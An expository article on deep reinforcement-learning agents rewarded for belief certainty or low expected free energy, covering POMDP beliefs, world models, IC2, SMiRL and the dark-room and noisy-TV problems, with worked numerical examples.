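# Deep reinforcement-learning agents rewarded for sharper beliefs and for low expected free energy

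## What are these agents, and where did the idea come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for what the agent has to learn. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game or distance covered by a robot. In two families of deep agents, the agent's own uncertainty provides some or all of the motive for acting. Agents in one family earn reward for being certain, or for becoming more certain, about a world they only partly see. Agents in the other choose actions by expected free energy (EFE), a score from theoretical neuroscience that combines the extent to which a plan is expected to lead to preferred observations with the amount of information it is expected to provide.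 Designers of both hope their agents will learn to navigate, and perhaps to keep their surroundings in order, before anyone has written a reward for a particular task.

### Belief and uncertainty in a two-room world

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built an environment called TwoRoom to test their agent IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture). A simplified version is a small grid with two rooms. In the busy room an object drifts at random, and the other room is empty. The agent can walk between the rooms but sees only the few cells around it. When the object is in view, the agent can stop it permanently.

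Such a situation is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of hidden states, actions and possible observations, a reward, and two probability rules. The transition rule T(s, a, s′) gives the chance that action a turns state s into state s′. The observation rule O(s′, a, o) gives the chance of then observing o. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In the picture, the hidden state is where the agent and the object are, and the observation is the handful of visible cells.

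Since the agent cannot see the hidden state, the best it can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution b over the possible states given everything it has observed and done. Bayes' rule says how to revise it after each step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where things have moved, the factor O corrects the prediction using the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

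Suppose the object is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the busy room, and the agent catches a glimpse that indicates the correct half 90% of the time. The glimpse indicates left. If we ignore movement for now, left scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and right scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each score by their total of 0.5 gives a belief of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is: H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), in bits (or in nats, with natural logarithms). The even belief has an entropy of 1 bit, and the belief after the glimpse has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A second glimpse that agrees with the first lowers the entropy to about 0.1 bits. One that disagrees returns the belief to fifty-fifty and the entropy to 1 bit. A single observation can therefore leave an agent less certain, although observations never increase entropy on average.

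A related quantity, the KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p is from another, q, and is defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ (p(s)/q(s)). It is zero when the two are equal. From the new belief to the old one, it is 0.53 bits, which equals the entropy that the glimpse removed because the old belief was even. Swapping the two beliefs gives 0.74 bits, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

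If the object can move and has a one in ten chance of crossing to the other half before the next glimpse, the prediction step weakens the belief from 0.9 to 0.82, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. If the agent had stopped the object, the belief would have stayed at 0.9. This is the basic reason to think a reward for certainty might teach an agent to control things as well as look at them.

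A policy is the rule that turns the current belief into an action. In a deep agent, this rule is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The value function gives this expected sum for each state or belief, so an agent can accept low rewards for a while to get higher ones later.

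Exact belief updating requires the rules T and O. Murphy calls computing the belief and the best policy "wildly intractable" even when both rules are known, and nobody can write them down for an agent that sees through a camera. Deep agents therefore learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment changes and what the agent will observe, and keep an approximate belief expressed in the model's internal variables.

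A reward is intrinsic when the agent computes it from its own observations, model or beliefs, and the task supplies none of it. A belief-sharpening reward is an intrinsic reward for being certain about the hidden state or for gaining information about it.

### Active sensing and rewards for knowledge

The idea of rewarding an agent for knowledge is older than deep learning. Active sensing is the problem of choosing actions to learn about something hidden, as a doctor does when ordering examinations. An ordinary POMDP can often express this problem by having the agent announce a diagnosis at the end and rewarding a correct one. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues pointed to cases where this fails. Surveillance has no last step at which to reward a correct guess. An agent can also know where a hidden object is without having seen it,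 if it has searched everywhere else. An ordinary POMDP reward depends only on the state and the action, which can be the same whether or not the agent knows the answer.

Their extension, the ρPOMDP, allows the reward to be any function ρ of the belief. The typical choice is

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. This is the largest possible entropy minus the actual entropy. In the two-halves example it pays nothing for the even belief, 0.53 after one glimpse and 1 for certainty. Araya-López and colleagues proved that when ρ is convex, which here means low in the middle and high towards the certain beliefs, the value function is convex too, and existing POMDP algorithms then need only small changes. They also considered the obvious objection, that information is only ever a means to something else and a well-posed problem should reward the something else. Their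 answer was practical. People do separate the job of finding things out from the job of using what was found, for instance when a robot explores an area and no one yet knows what is in it.

The framework is still in use, both to reward certainty and to reward uncertainty. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) mentions covert and privacy-preserving control as applications in which the reward should favor more uncertainty about the state. But the 2010 algorithms assumed a known model and, for the most part, a finite list of states, and they could not work directly from pixels.

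### The free-energy principle and surprise

The second source of the idea is neuroscience, in the free-energy principle that Karl Friston and colleagues put forward from 2006 on. *Deep Active Inference* (Ueltzhöffer, 2018) retells the argument. An organism has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow bounds to stay alive, so its distribution over its own states must have low entropy. It can observe those states only through its senses, but if the senses track the relevant states about equally well everywhere, low entropy in the sensations implies low entropy in the states. Over a long time, average entropy equals average surprise, where the surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of its probability under the organism's model. The organism should therefore avoid surprising observations.

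Surprise is hard to compute because it involves summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, gave this as the reason for introducing free energy. An agent can evaluate variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise, and reduce that instead. It can do so by updating its beliefs to fit its observations or by acting to bring about observations it expects. Active inference is the theory that perception and action share this objective. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, wrote that "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises."

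The argument's step from sensations to states assumes something close to a smooth one-to-one correspondence between the two. Rhinehart and colleagues object that no such correspondence exists when an agent can't see most of the world, and their objection looks right for the two-room grid. In the empty room, every observation is the same whatever the object is doing next door, so the observations can have zero entropy while the object's position has high entropy. Ueltzhöffer notes that more general versions of active inference relax the assumption.

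Most early active-inference models were small and hand-built. Ueltzhöffer, in work first posted in 2017, replaced the hand-built parts with neural networks and introduced the name "deep active inference" for an agent that learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The agent's goal was encoded as a prior expectation of being at the target, with no separate reward. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, regard this as a difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, where each environment comes with its own reward signal. An active-inference agent carries its preferences from one environment to the next.

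Surprise then crossed into mainstream reinforcement learning. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, took inspiration from Friston but kept the standard machinery of rewards and policies. Their agent fits a simple probability model p to the states it has visited so far in the current episode, and its reward for reaching a state s is

r = log p(s).

Returning to a state that accounts for half of the episode so far earns a reward of about −0.7, while reaching a state with a probability of one in a hundred earns about −4.6. Because the model changes after every step, the same state can earn different rewards at different times. To keep the learning problem well defined, the policy receives the model's current parameters and the time step along with the state.

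In a calm environment, an agent rewarded for familiar observations can end up doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments, where new things happen whether or not the agent acts. In Tetris the pieces keep falling, and the only way to keep the board looking familiar is to clear rows. Without access to the score, the agent played almost perfectly, with no deaths, about as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in both settings. They piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff in the humanoid task.

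The theory behind SMiRL assumes that the agent observes the full state, but one of its tests limited the agent's view. In that test, enemies pursued the agent through a haunted house, and the low-surprise solution was to find a room they could not enter and stay there. Hiding made sense in that setting, but an agent that avoided its environment altogether would do the same.

### The dark room and the noisy television

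Critics of the free-energy principle had already objected that if animals aim to avoid surprise, their best course seems to be to find a dark, silent room and never leave it, which they plainly don't do. The standard reply, given in Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise is always relative to a model. An animal whose model includes being fed and watered would be very surprised to starve in a dark room.

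The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the psychologists Sun and Firestone objected in 2020 that it risks making the theory untestable, since whatever an animal does can count as what it expected. Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered the same year, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent must learn how its world works to keep surprise low over a long future, and so it should accept some surprise now. Expected free energy makes this precise with a term that rewards expected information. The dispute continues. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raising the dark room problem again and gives the same model-relative answer.

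An artificial agent has no evolved expectation of being fed. If its model of the familiar starts from scratch in each episode, as SMiRL's normally does, the empty room in the two-room grid is the least surprising place to be. Rhinehart and colleagues designed IC2 to avoid this failure by computing the reward from beliefs about the hidden state instead of from observations. IC2 earns most when its current belief stays close to the average of its beliefs over the episode. An agent in the empty room still has a spread-out belief about the object next door, so hiding there lowers its reward, provided that its world model represents the object. An agent that has never come across the object has no such uncertainty.

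The two lines of research solved the dark-room problem differently, one by scoring beliefs and the other by adding preferences and a reward for information. They are more similar than their terminology suggests. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, proved that for certain problems minimizing EFE yields the same policy as solving a ρPOMDP whose belief reward is expected information gain. The proof covers problems where the hidden state stays the same while the agent gathers information, as in medical testing, but not searches for a moving object.

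Rewards for information have their own problem, nearly the reverse of the dark room. The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error, on the theory that whatever the agent predicts badly is worth learning about. But some things always stay unpredictable, so the agent can keep collecting reward from them without learning anything. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze; the usual example is a television showing random channels. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put such a television in a maze. It drastically slowed their curious agents, though some found the goal consistently given enough time.

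*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-TV problem and its first proposed solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 papers. The solution is to reward the decrease in prediction error over time, which pure noise cannot provide. It still helped when *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested curiosity rewards on a grid that was half learnable and half pure noise. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the learnable half was 7.1 with Schmidhuber's original reward and 2.9 with this solution.

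A reward for information about the hidden state is more selective than a reward for raw prediction error, because it gives the agent nothing for noise that reveals nothing about the state. But the agent is still rewarded for watching the drifting object, because the object's position is part of the hidden state and each move creates new uncertainty that the next look removes. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the object in view, but none to stop it from moving.

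In the two-room grid, an agent may watch, hide or stabilize. A watcher follows the object and leaves it moving. A hider goes to the empty room, where it neither sees the object nor affects it. A stabilizer acts to stop unpredictable changes in its environment, so it finds the object and stops it, and can then know where it is without looking. Watchers and stabilizers may both end up with sharp beliefs, and hiders and stabilizers may both end up with predictable observations, so a high reward isn't enough to tell which strategy an agent has learned, and someone has to check whether the object is still moving.

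## How does a deep agent form a belief about what it cannot see?

At each step, an agent in the two-room grid receives only a small color image, and its world model has to turn these images into a belief. The model represents the hidden state with a latent state z, a set of numbers with no preset meaning, and the agent's belief is a probability distribution over z. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats such a learned state as an approximation to the exact belief, one that compresses the agent's history and should keep whatever matters for prediction and action. What the compression leaves out matters a great deal when the agent's reward depends on its belief.

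### Prediction, correction and reconstruction

The usual world model has three parts. A prior network uses the previous latent state and the last action to assign probabilities to the next latent state, before the new image arrives. A posterior network uses the image to correct this prediction, and its output is the belief. A decoder then reconstructs the image from the latent state. The true state is not available for training, so the prior and posterior networks have to be checked against the image instead.

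Training adjusts all three to raise one quantity, the evidence lower bound:

L = Σₜ ( E[log p(oₜ | zₜ)] − E[KL( q(zₜ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )] )

Here q is the posterior, the first p is the decoder and the second p is the prior. The symbol E stands for an average over latent states drawn from the posterior. L is never larger than the log-probability that the model gives to the images the agent received, hence the name. With its sign reversed it is the variational free energy of active inference, as Mazzaglia and colleagues point out, so the two families of agents train their world models on the same loss. (In the IC2 paper the first logarithm is missing from the printed formula, presumably by mistake.)

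The first term rewards latent states from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. The second penalizes every correction the image makes to the prediction. This penalty discourages encoding unhelpful details in the posterior and trains the prior to predict the posterior. An object on a regular path adds almost nothing to the penalty once the prior has learned the path, while one that moves at random keeps adding to it.

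The balance between the terms determines what the model represents. IC2's decoder treats each pixel value as a Gaussian with a variance of 1, so the error for each value is half the squared difference. Suppose an object covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 in each of three color channels. Leaving it out of the picture adds 4 × 3 × 0.5² / 2 = 1.5 nats to the loss. If the object could have jumped to any of 25 visible cells with equal probability, recording where it went adds ln 25 = 3.2 nats. On that image alone, the loss is lower if the model ignores the object. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn of this weakness in pixel-by-pixel losses, which can lead a model to skip small but important features and use its capacity on the texture of a wall. The model is more likely to represent larger objects and objects whose movements are partly predictable.

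### The world model of IC2

IC2's latent state has 16 categorical variables, each with 16 possible values. That allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, but if the variables are independent, 256 probabilities are enough to describe a belief. Such a belief has an entropy of at most 64 bits. Training determines what each variable encodes, and none is assigned to a particular object.

The prior is recurrent, which means it keeps a memory, here 256 numbers, that it updates at every step from the latent state and the action. Another layer computes 256 logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) from this memory. A softmax function then turns each group of 16 logits into probabilities that add up to one.

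The posterior starts from the same logits. Convolutional layers reduce the picture to 1,024 features, and another layer uses these and the action to compute a second set of 256 logits. The model adds the two sets and applies the softmax again. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this step has the form of Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the belief in "left" had weakened to 0.82 because the object might have crossed over. That probability equals odds of 4.6 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.5. A new glimpse of the object on the left that is 90% reliable has odds of 9 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.2. The logarithms sum to 3.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98.

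If an image contains no information about a variable, the ideal correction adds the same number to all of the variable's 16 logits, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The agent can therefore keep a belief about an object after it disappears from view, and that belief can become less certain as the prior accounts for the object's possible moves. Training pushes the networks towards this behavior but doesn't guarantee it.

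The prior also has a limitation. It takes one definite latent state as its input, so a model that sampled a single state and predicted from there would forget that the object might have been elsewhere. Rhinehart and colleagues use five samples, or particles, and compute a posterior from each. The belief is a weighted mixture of the five. A particle's weight is proportional to

p(z′ | z, a) · p(o | z) / q(z′ | z, a, o),

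where z is the particle's old latent state and z′ its new one. Particles that fit the transition and the image well count for more, and the division corrects for having drawn z′ from the posterior. A mixture can also express a belief such as "either the blue object is on the left and the green one on the right, or the reverse", which independent variables cannot. Still, five is a small number for the larger version of TwoRoom, where five objects move about at once.

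The agent's policy receives the parameters of the posterior, so it acts on the belief rather than the raw image. To keep the implementation simple, Rhinehart and colleagues did not let the policy's training signal flow back into the world model. This also prevents the agent from raising its reward by directly adjusting the model to be more certain, though it can still influence the model indirectly through the data it collects.

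### Cheaper and more common designs

The simplest alternative is the encoder of a standard variational autoencoder, which takes only the current frame, or the last few, and outputs a mean and a spread for each latent variable. Its prior is a fixed bell curve that predicts nothing. This is adequate when those frames show everything that matters, but once an object leaves them, the belief is the same whether the agent saw the object a moment ago or never. A reward for certainty computed from such beliefs could therefore apply only to what those frames show.

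In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020), Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues fed the encoder the previous latent sample and the last action along with the observation. Their model, which had only four latent numbers and 20 hidden units per network, had to drive a car up a hill using a noisy position sensor and no speedometer. When the car started at a random speed, the model's predictions after the first reading were widely scattered, as they should have been. When it always started at rest, the entropy terms were about ten times smaller. The model gives a distribution for the next step only, so to look further ahead, Çatal and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories for each plan and fitted a Gaussian to the results.

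The most common design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer agents made standard. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes its latent state as combining a deterministic memory h, which captures long-term dependencies, with a random part z, which captures uncertainty. IC2's model resembles the categorical version of the RSSM but adds the particles. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats the posterior over z as the agent's belief. It reports that recurrent world models maintain coherent beliefs for thousands of steps in NetHack, a dungeon game whose map is only partly visible.

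It is risky to treat the entropy of z as the agent's whole uncertainty, because much of what the agent remembers is in h, a single vector with no spread. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the same problem in recurrent networks generally, where it is unclear which part of a single hidden summary represents the uncertainty. The paper proposes keeping two summaries, one for the best estimate and one for the uncertainty about it, and giving both to the policy.

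RSSM training also has a known bias toward overestimating how random transitions are. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) explains the bias with a story. A stranger tells you there is a hamster in a box, you believe it, and then a cat jumps out. You would sensibly conclude that the stranger lied, but a model that never revises its beliefs about earlier steps can only fit the cat by treating hamsters as sometimes turning into cats. Becker and Neumann confirmed the effect on a small linear system for which they could compute the right answer. The RSSM loss greatly overestimated the randomness of the transitions, whereas a loss that let later observations correct earlier beliefs estimated it correctly.

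The bias helps in ordinary control tasks, where Becker and Neumann think it prevents too much trust in the model, but it hurt performance in tasks with occlusions and missing images. IC2's loss has the same form, so its belief about an object out of sight may become uncertain too quickly, and the agent may still believe that an object it has stopped could move. Either error would distort a reward for certainty.

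Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, use a lighter design for an agent that plans by EFE. Their filter is a plain feedforward network that takes the latest action and observation, plus a latent state drawn from the old belief, and directly outputs the new belief. Such a filter is "amortized", meaning that it learns to infer beliefs during training instead of solving each inference from scratch. The model's distinguishing feature is how it treats a different kind of uncertainty.

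### Uncertainty about the state and about the model

An agent may be uncertain about the hidden state, such as where an object is, and also about the parameters of its world model, which determine its predictions of how objects move and what the "stop" action does to them. Looking at the object removes the first kind of uncertainty, but only until the object moves again. Removing the second kind takes data, and what the agent learns carries over to later episodes. A network with a single set of weights can express the first kind in its belief but has no measure of the second. Mazzaglia and colleagues noted in 2022 that several active-inference agents neglected uncertainty about the parameters.

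One remedy is an ensemble, a set of models that have all learned the same task but differ where data were scarce. IC2 has seven versions of its transition model, which Rhinehart and colleagues gather in the course of training. Their measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among the seven about the latent state that came next:

rₑ = Var over i of [ log pᵢ(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ].

If an object drifts at random and all seven models give its actual move a probability of 0.25, the variance is zero, even though the move was unpredictable. If the agent tries an unfamiliar action and three models give the outcome a probability of 0.9 while four give it 0.1, the variance is about 1.2. The measure therefore ignores randomness once the models have learned its probabilities, which protects the agent from the noisy-television problem.

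Nuijten and de Vries get a similar measure from one model by making only its last layer Bayesian. The earlier layers turn the latent state and action into a vector of features φ, and the last layer is a linear regression on those features. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the regression weights instead of a single estimate. The mathematics of linear regression then gives the variance of the next latent state exactly, as the ordinary noise multiplied by

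1 + φᵀSφ, with S = (αI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹.

Φ contains the features of all past transitions, and α sets how tightly the weights were constrained before any data came in. With a single feature of value 1 and α = 1, S starts at 1 and the factor at 2. After nine similar transitions, S is 0.1 and the factor is 1.1. The expected information about the weights is half the logarithm of this factor for each latent dimension, so it falls from 0.35 to 0.05 nats. After one episode on a pendulum, Nuijten and de Vries measured a median of 0.038 nats in regions the agent had visited and 0.105 nats in regions it had not.

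This takes far less computation than running several networks, but it treats the features as given and so ignores uncertainty about whether they are the right ones. The model also assumes the same amount of noise in every state. That was harmless on the pendulum, but it would be a serious defect in the two-room grid, because the model would assign a stopped object as much transition noise as a moving one. A reward for low latent entropy would then give the agent little reason to stop the object. When Nuijten and de Vries put walls beside the track of a cart, the model could not represent the collisions, which made up 18% of the data and 62% of the error in the cart's predicted velocity.

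Ensembles can also miss prediction errors in latent space. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested trained RSSMs on 50-step predictions in four simulated robot tasks, with and without new images along the way, and measured disagreement among five additional networks. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was appropriately high at first. Without new images, it soon fell to the level of familiar states, although the predictions were drifting further from the simulation. The predictions had moved into well-known regions of the latent space, where all five networks agreed. When new images corrected the latent state at each step, the predictions stayed accurate or became so.

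IC2 updates its beliefs with a new image at every step, but an image of the empty room gives almost no information about an object in the busy one. The belief about that object is in effect a long prediction without observations, much like those that went wrong in this experiment. Berger and colleagues studied robots in plain view, so applying their result to hidden objects is an extrapolation, but beliefs about hidden objects are exactly what IC2's reward was meant to improve.

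### A reward computed from the agent's own model

When an agent is rewarded for sharper beliefs, its world model determines both what it perceives and how much reward it receives. Rhinehart and colleagues note that if the model cannot represent moving objects, or the agent never meets any, the agent may as well stand still. Its beliefs are then perfectly sharp because they leave out everything that moves.

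Their solution is a second policy used only to collect data. In every round of training, the control policy and the exploration policy each play 20 episodes, and the world model learns from all 40. The exploration policy is rewarded for ensemble disagreement rₑ, so it goes where the model is still unreliable. The control policy is rewarded for stable beliefs and trains only on its own episodes, so the exploration policy helps it only by improving the model.

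The division of labor makes sense because an agent trained to avoid surprise would collect little surprising data. However, the seven models disagree about latent states, so an object that the posterior ignores completely causes no disagreement. The exploration policy may still find the object by chance, but the model will represent it only if the training loss makes it do so, and the four-pixel calculation shows why that can fail.

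More recent work supports the general idea that such a policy is useful. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a Dreamer-type model with 350 million parameters on 200 control tasks and found that its errors clustered where it had little training data. In a maze it had never encountered, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. When Hansen and Wang rewarded collecting data where errors were likely, 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to a new environment.

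The maze also shows how an agent can be certain but wrong. A model that mistakes an unfamiliar scene for a familiar one may still be highly confident, and a reward for low entropy is the same whether an equally confident belief is right or wrong. Nuijten and de Vries give the overconfidence of ordinary networks on unfamiliar inputs as a reason for their Bayesian layer.

These beliefs are well calibrated if things the model gives a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, studied calibration in models that predict video of robot arms. These models normally give no indication of their confidence, so they added a network that estimates, for each small patch of a predicted frame, the probability that the patch is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. One of the losses they used is the Brier score, the squared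 difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if accurate, 0 if not). This loss is lowest on average when the stated probability is correct. If 70% of patches are accurate, for example, the average loss is 0.21 when the network states 70% for each patch and 0.30 when it states 100%. Mei and colleagues report well-calibrated estimates on robot data, and the method also detected unfamiliar conditions on a real arm. But the training needs a real frame to compare with each predicted one, and no real frame shows an object hidden behind a wall.

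*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) divides the error in a belief into parts from the learned observation rule, the learned transition rule and the previous belief, and proves bounds on the total under certain assumptions. It also notes that a Bayesian update does not always bring two different beliefs closer together and can drive them further apart, so an early mistake may persist. In experiments, Berger and colleagues measured the error of latent predictions, and Mei and colleagues measured the calibration of visible ones. Neither group tested whether an agent's confidence in its beliefs about things out of view matches how often those beliefs are correct, which IC2's reward depends on.

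### The hallucination problem

Even an agent with perfect beliefs can exploit a reward computed from them. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case with the opposite aim to IC2's, in which the agent should visit as many different states as possible, so the natural goal is high entropy of the states visited in an episode. An agent that can't see the true states might draw a state from its belief at each step and maximize the entropy of those samples. But samples from a vague belief are spread out even when the agent stays still, so it can score well by keeping its belief vague. If it stays in one cell of a nine-cell room while its belief is spread evenly over the whole room, the true entropy is zero, but the entropy of the samples approaches ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

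Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem. In most work on world models, including Hansen and Wang's and *MEND* (2026), a hallucination is instead a prediction of something that could not happen. In the problem Zamboni and colleagues describe, every belief may be correct, and the fault lies in the agent's incentive.

They also derived a lower bound on the true entropy from the believed entropy. Let p be the probability that a sampled sequence of states has at least as much entropy as the true one, and let S be the number of states. For a given true sequence, the true entropy is at least (believed entropy − p · ln S) / (1 − p). On a grid of 36 cells, a believed entropy of 1.8 nats means the true entropy is at least 1.76 nats if p is 2%, but the bound is close to zero if p is 50%.

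Zamboni and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the entropy of each belief, so that the agent is rewarded for visiting many states but penalized for being unsure which ones. They tested it on small grids where the agent saw a noisy version of its position, or only which room or which half of the grid it was in. With exact beliefs, the agent without the penalty was "severely hallucinated", and the penalty reduced the effect. The penalized agent always learned faster or ended with a higher true entropy than the unpenalized one. It also performed better when they added noise to the beliefs.

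The penalty, with its sign reversed, is the simplest belief-sharpening reward. IC2's family of agents pursues that reward as a goal, while here it serves as a safeguard. Those agents face the opposite danger, which is that they collect reward for unjustified certainty. An agent with exact beliefs can always make itself more uncertain by not looking, but it cannot make itself wrongly certain on average, because exact beliefs are calibrated. False certainty requires errors in the world model, and a policy trained for millions of steps on a reward for certainty has many chances to find them.

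## How is certainty turned into a reward?

Certainty can mean that a belief is sharp now, has just become sharper, or has stayed the same for a long time, and each meaning leads to a different reward. Rhinehart and colleagues trained one agent design on five rewards computed from its beliefs. One of these, IC2, does not reward sharpness.

### Five rewards computed from beliefs

Let qₜ be the agent's belief at step t and q̄ₜ the average of its beliefs from the start of the episode through step t. This average is the agent's running estimate of its latent visitation, and computing it only requires storing every belief. Below, E is an average over latent states z drawn from the current belief.

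The certainty reward is the negative entropy of the belief:

r = −H(qₜ) = E[log qₜ(z)]

The reward is the negative entropy of the agent's belief, which is zero when the belief is concentrated on one state and negative otherwise. Apart from a constant, this is the typical reward of a ρPOMDP. An object on a fully predictable path does not lower the reward, so the agent has no reason to stop it.

The information-gain reward measures how far the latest image moved the belief away from the model's prediction:

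r = E[KL(qₜ ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))], averaged over zₜ₋₁ from the previous belief

The same quantity is the penalty in the world model's training loss, so the model is trained to reduce it while the policy is rewarded for increasing it.

Rhinehart and colleagues describe minimizing belief entropy as equivalent to maximizing expected information gain. Expected gain is the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the expected entropy of its belief after seeing the image, so the two goals coincide if actions affect only what the agent sees. The paper acknowledges that an agent that can also disturb its surroundings can gain information by making them harder to predict and then looking. An agent that sets off chaotic events may gain more information than one that stands still, yet end up less certain.

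The printed formula has a further problem, because it averages over earlier states outside the KL divergence. Suppose a particle stays in its cell with probability 0.97 and moves to each of three other cells with probability 0.01, and the agent has no idea where the particle is. With no new observation, the belief stays uniform. But given any one earlier cell, the model predicts that the particle is almost certainly still there, and the divergence of the uniform belief from that prediction is 3.0 bits, so the agent would earn a large reward without learning anything. IC2's filter computes a separate posterior for each of its five samples, and the false gain disappears if the divergence is also computed sample by sample.

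The niche-creation reward is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs instead of observations:

r = E[log q̄ₜ(z)]

An agent earns the most reward when its belief is sharp and stays on the same latent state throughout the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues motivate this reward with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door between two chambers. If the demon only tracked the molecules, it would know where they were, but they would still visit every part of both chambers. Sorting them reduces the number of places each one visits.

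The IC2 reward is the negative KL divergence from the current belief to the latent visitation:

r = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄ₜ) = E[log q̄ₜ(z)] + H(qₜ)

IC2 is niche creation plus the entropy of the current belief. This entropy term is the certainty reward with its sign reversed. Rhinehart and colleagues include it as an exploration bonus, which might help the agent find a broader niche. The fifth reward is the sum of niche creation and information gain.

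Averaging over an episode of T steps makes the difference clearer. If q̄ is the average belief over the whole episode, then

average niche creation = −H(q̄)

average IC2 = −[ H(q̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(qₜ) ]

The paper's stated aim is to minimize the entropy of the latent visitation, which niche creation does. The IC2 penalty is that entropy minus the mean entropy of the beliefs, so it measures only how much the beliefs vary over time. A belief that never changes has no penalty, however vague it is. In training, the agent uses the running average q̄ₜ, so these equations describe the long run.

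### A watcher, a tagger and a hider

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows what each reward favors. At every step, a particle jumps to one of four cells with equal probability. The example compares three agents. The watcher always sees the particle. The tagger has frozen the particle and knows where it is. The hider never looks and keeps a uniform belief over the cells. The table gives each agent's long-run reward in bits per step.

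| Reward | Watcher | Tagger | Hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Information gain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| IC2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The watcher's belief is certain at every step, but each look corrects a uniform prediction, which yields 2 bits. Over time its beliefs cover all four cells equally, so the visitation gives the current cell a probability of one quarter, and log₂ ¼ is −2. The hider's belief equals its own average, so IC2 applies no penalty.

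Only niche creation singles out the tagger. Certainty and the sum reward do not distinguish it from the watcher, IC2 does not distinguish it from the hider, and information gain favors the watcher.

Some of these ties occur only with a single particle. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent in TwoRoom can rarely see both particles at once. If the watcher follows one of two particles and never sees the other, certainty is −2 for the watcher, 0 for the tagger of both particles and −4 for the hider. The sum reward gives the same values, so both now favor tagging. IC2 gives −2, 0 and 0, so it still does not distinguish the tagger from the hider.

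When an agent hides, its uncertainty about the object next door lowers the certainty and niche-creation rewards for as long as the uncertainty lasts, but lowers the IC2 reward only while the agent's belief about the object is changing. For example, if the agent sees the jumping particle on the first step and never again, the IC2 penalty is 0.42 bits on the second step and 0.02 bits on the tenth.

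Over a finite episode, IC2 can even favor an agent that never looks for the particle over one that finds it. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform belief, comes across the particle on step 11 and freezes it at once. Its new, sharp belief is far from the average of its earlier ones, and over 100 steps the IC2 penalties add up to about 29 bits. An agent that never looks has no penalty. Under niche creation, the first agent scores about −49 bits and the second about −200.

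Trained IC2 agents still stopped particles, so the ideal case does not fully describe what happens with learned beliefs. The agents may have done this because a belief built from five samples fluctuates when an object is out of sight, and IC2 penalizes fluctuation.

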